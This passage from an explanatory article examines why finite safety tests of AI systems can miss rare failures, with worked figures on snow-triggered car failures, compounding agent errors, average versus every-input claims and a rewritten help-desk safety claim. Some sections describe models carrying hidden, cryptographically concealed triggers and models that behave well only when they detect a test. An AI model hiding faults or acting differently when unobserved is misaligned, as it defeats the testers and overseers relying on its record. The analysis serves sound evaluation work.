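The second factor is the probability that the test contains no triggers. If it contains none, both models produce the same kind of test record, so the tester cannot tell them apart.

A trigger doesn't have to be secret or malicious. One of Srivastava's examples is a driverless car that was rarely tested in snow and then sold to someone in a snowy region. Suppose it snows on 1 in 1,000 test drives but on half of the owner's drives. A safe car never fails, while an unsafe one fails whenever it snows, so L is 1 and their true failure rates for this owner are zero and 50 percent.

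| Test drives | Chance that none were in snow | Smallest possible average error, for the worse of the two cars |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 11.3 percentage points |
| 1,000 | 37% | 4.6 percentage points |
| 2,996 | 5% | 0.6 percentage points |

On average, the tester needs 1,000 drives to see snow once. The tester needs 2,996 drives for a 95 percent chance of seeing it and 4,606 for a 99 percent chance. (The earlier table of clean test results gave 2,995 for the same rate because the figures here use Srivastava's approximation.) These numbers depend only on how rare snow is in testing, but the harm depends on how common it is in use.

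Testers who think of snow need far fewer drives because they can deliberately test the car in it. If the car completes 59 snowy drives without failing, they can be 95 percent confident that it fails on less than 5 percent of such drives. They need the large samples only for triggers that nobody has thought to test.

Srivastava also considers testers who choose each input based on earlier results. If the triggers are scattered at random among all possible inputs, m tests still have at most an mε chance of finding one. But such triggers would, on average, be just as rare in use, so this result concerns small risks. To show that triggers can be common in use but practically impossible to find, Srivastava assumes that someone has a secret key for constructing them. The proof relies on standard cryptographic assumptions.

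Inspecting a model's internal activity may reveal triggers that its outputs do not. But Srivastava's procedure for turning such an inspection into a failure rate requires samples from actual use. The results also concern worst cases, and Srivastava acknowledges that they don't show that ordinary trained models have hidden triggers.

### Models that recognise a test

If a model behaves well only when it detects a test, the trigger for bad behaviour is any sign that the situation is real. Almost no test inputs contain such a sign and almost all real ones do, so ε is close to zero and δ is close to one. Running more tests of the same kind adds very little evidence of safety.

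*Distributional shifts*, a forum discussion, describes a difference between training and use that remains even if the inputs have the same subjects and wording. Wrong answers have consequences only in use. A system that could detect this difference might behave well until a wrong answer would do serious damage. A tester who compared only the languages and topics of inputs from training and use would find nothing unusual.

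Simulated deployments remove many of the clues that reveal a test, but nobody can show that they remove all of them. Positive controls can also mislead testers if the control model doesn't hide the fault. Testers may find the fault easily in that model, then overestimate their chance of finding it in a model that hides it.

### Agents that change their own inputs

The formula for the probability of failure, Σ P(x) · F(x), treats the pattern of use P as separate from the system's failures F. But an agent's actions affect what it encounters next, so P depends partly on the agent. Zhao therefore includes goals and ways of interacting in the distribution that a language model has to handle.

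Suppose an agent that updates a company's accounts makes a mistake on 1 percent of steps when the previous step was right. After a mistake, it usually builds on the wrong figure, and its next step is wrong 90 percent of the time. A test of single steps from correct accounts would show an error rate of 1 percent, but when the agent works alone for a long time, about 9 percent of its steps will be wrong.

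Records of an earlier agent's work may not help, because they lack the situations that only the new agent's mistakes would create. Testing the new agent on complete tasks avoids this problem, but each task then counts as one trial, however many steps it has, so testers need far more work to collect the same number of independent results.

### Opportunities that no earlier model had

The forum post *Broadening the training set for alignment* illustrates degrees of novelty with a network that learns to recognise forks. If the network trains on forks with three and five tines, a four-tined fork falls between the familiar cases, and a six-tined fork falls outside them in one respect. A two-tined wooden fork seen from below through a glass table is far from them in several respects. The post describes this last case as close to hoping that a model trained as a chatbot would behave well if it were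 running the world.

Chat records can't show what a model would do with great power, because no chatbot has had it. A clean record might reflect good behaviour or only a lack of opportunity, and counting more conversations doesn't show which.

The post proposes training models on invented versions of such decisions, so that training covers more of what they may face later. This could help with situations that people can imagine. The post also warns that the new examples may conflict with what the rest of training rewards. A capable model could detect the conflict and resolve it in a way its developers did not intend, so good results in the invented scenarios might give false confidence.

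Wang and colleagues call a deployment open-ended if nobody can list in advance the changes that may occur in it. No training or test set fixed beforehand can cover every such change. They recommend systems that notice unfamiliar inputs and respond by looking something up, using a tool, declining to answer or asking a person. This would reduce the harm from some unexpected changes, but only when the system notices them, and Wang and colleagues concede that tools and searches introduce new failures.

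Developers can also control the opportunities an agent gets. A company could let an agent make payments of up to £10 before it allows payments of £10,000. The small payments would provide evidence about the agent's competence, but weaker evidence about its honesty, since an agent might have little reason to steal £10.

### An average and every member of a set

People often support a claim about every input in a set with evidence about the average input. For example, they might show that an assistant rarely reveals private data and conclude that nothing a customer types will make it do so.

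Random sampling works well for averages, however large the population. For example, 2,995 clean results are enough to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, whether there are a million conversations or a billion. But if exactly one of a million possible messages causes a failure, a test of 2,995 different messages has only a 0.3 percent chance of including it. For a 95 percent chance, testers would have to try 950,000 messages.

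| Claim | Evidence that would support it | Does one failure refute it? |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations fail | 2,995 random conversations without a failure | No |
| Fewer than 1 in 100 fail in each of twenty named groups | 597 random conversations from each group without a failure | No |
| No possible message causes a failure | A check of every message, a proof, or a barrier outside the model | Yes |

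The figure for twenty groups is higher than the 299 needed for one because the 95 percent confidence level must hold for all twenty at once. A claim of this kind keeps the average from hiding a small group's results, but only if someone has named the group.

Checking every prompt is rarely possible, and even one prompt can be hard to check because a model's answers to it vary. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, study the probability that a model gives a harmful answer to a fixed prompt, where there are far too many possible answers to check them all. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) observes that many safety tests sample only one answer per prompt, and that even hundreds are probably too few to reveal rare misbehaviour.

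Nazeri and colleagues get more information by searching the tree of possible answers. Each branch is a choice of next token, and the model assigns it a probability. Once the opening of an answer is harmful, they count every continuation as harmful too. The probability of that opening is a lower bound on the probability of a harmful answer, and each further harmful opening on a separate branch raises the bound. They steer the search towards openings that are likely to be harmful, but they calculate the bound from the original model's probabilities, so it holds even if the steering is poor.

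If the program that labels the answers is right, this method can prove that a model sometimes gives harmful ones, but not that it never does. A search that finds no harmful answers still leaves most of the tree unexplored.

Guarantees about every case can also make a system less useful. *Reflections and Fragments* (2026) considers a monitor that learns from examples to detect harmful combinations of individually harmless pieces of information. It shows that certifying safety in the worst case can have serious drawbacks when the examples contain no informative failures, even for a simple kind of rule. A monitor that must catch every harmful combination may block many harmless conversations.

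A barrier outside the model is often the most practical way to support a safety claim about every possible message. If a billing assistant has no permission to change accounts, nothing a customer types can make it change one. Engineers can check the permission system without predicting what customers will say. The guarantee covers only that action, so the assistant could still give bad advice.

### Three conditions and a rewritten claim

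Kaur gives three conditions that a safety test must meet to support a claim about use:

- **Statistical sufficiency:** there are enough independent trials to distinguish an acceptable failure rate from an unacceptable one.
- **Distributional validity:** the test inputs represent the inputs the model will receive in use.
- **Structural generalization:** passing the test reflects a property that also holds for new wordings and new methods of attack.

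How many trials are enough depends on how bad a mistake would be. Suppose a regulator thinks that releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and initially considers failure rates of 1 percent and 0.5 percent equally likely. Kaur calculates that the regulator should require 915 prompts without a failure. If both rates are ten times lower, the number rises to 9,204.

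A larger sample doesn't help with the other two conditions. Distributional validity requires someone to choose a population, and a sample of past use can't represent future attacks or new opportunities. For structural generalization, Kaur recommends reporting how consistently a model responds to different wordings of the same request, and how much better attacks from new families work than attacks from known families.

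Suppose the supplier of the Cardiff help desk's assistant claims it "is safe, even on out-of-distribution inputs". The claim leaves out the population, the description of the inputs, the period and the kind of attacker. The table gives a checkable version, with invented results.

| Part of the claim | Rewritten version |
|---|---|
| System | Version 4 of the assistant, with its December 2026 system prompt and no permission to change accounts |
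| Population | Customers' conversations with the Cardiff help desk |
| Description | Conversations grouped by language, Welsh or English |
| Period | January to March 2027, assuming that conversations resemble those of the previous three months |
| Failure | Materially wrong advice, or disclosure of another customer's data |
| Result | No failures when the assistant replied to 750 randomly chosen past conversations in each language. With 95 percent confidence, the failure rate is below 0.5 percent in both |
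| Adversary | Ten testers, each with one day and no access to the model's internals, tried separately to obtain another customer's data, and none succeeded |
| Expiry | 31 March 2027, or any earlier change to the model, the system prompt or the documents it uses |

Mukundan and colleagues also want an institution to state which decisions depend on the claim and who can suspend the system if monitoring reveals a problem.

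The rewritten claim doesn't use the phrase "out of distribution", and its weak points are easier to find. Ten unsuccessful attempts are compatible with a success rate of up to 26 percent for testers of this kind. A help desk that held sensitive medical records might want at least 59 attempts, which would lower the limit to 5 percent if they all failed. It might also want a positive control to show that the testers can find such a fault. The claim doesn't cover conversations in Polish or an attacker who spends a month on the problem. If the help desk later allows the assistant to issue refunds, none of the 1,500 conversations will show how it handles them.
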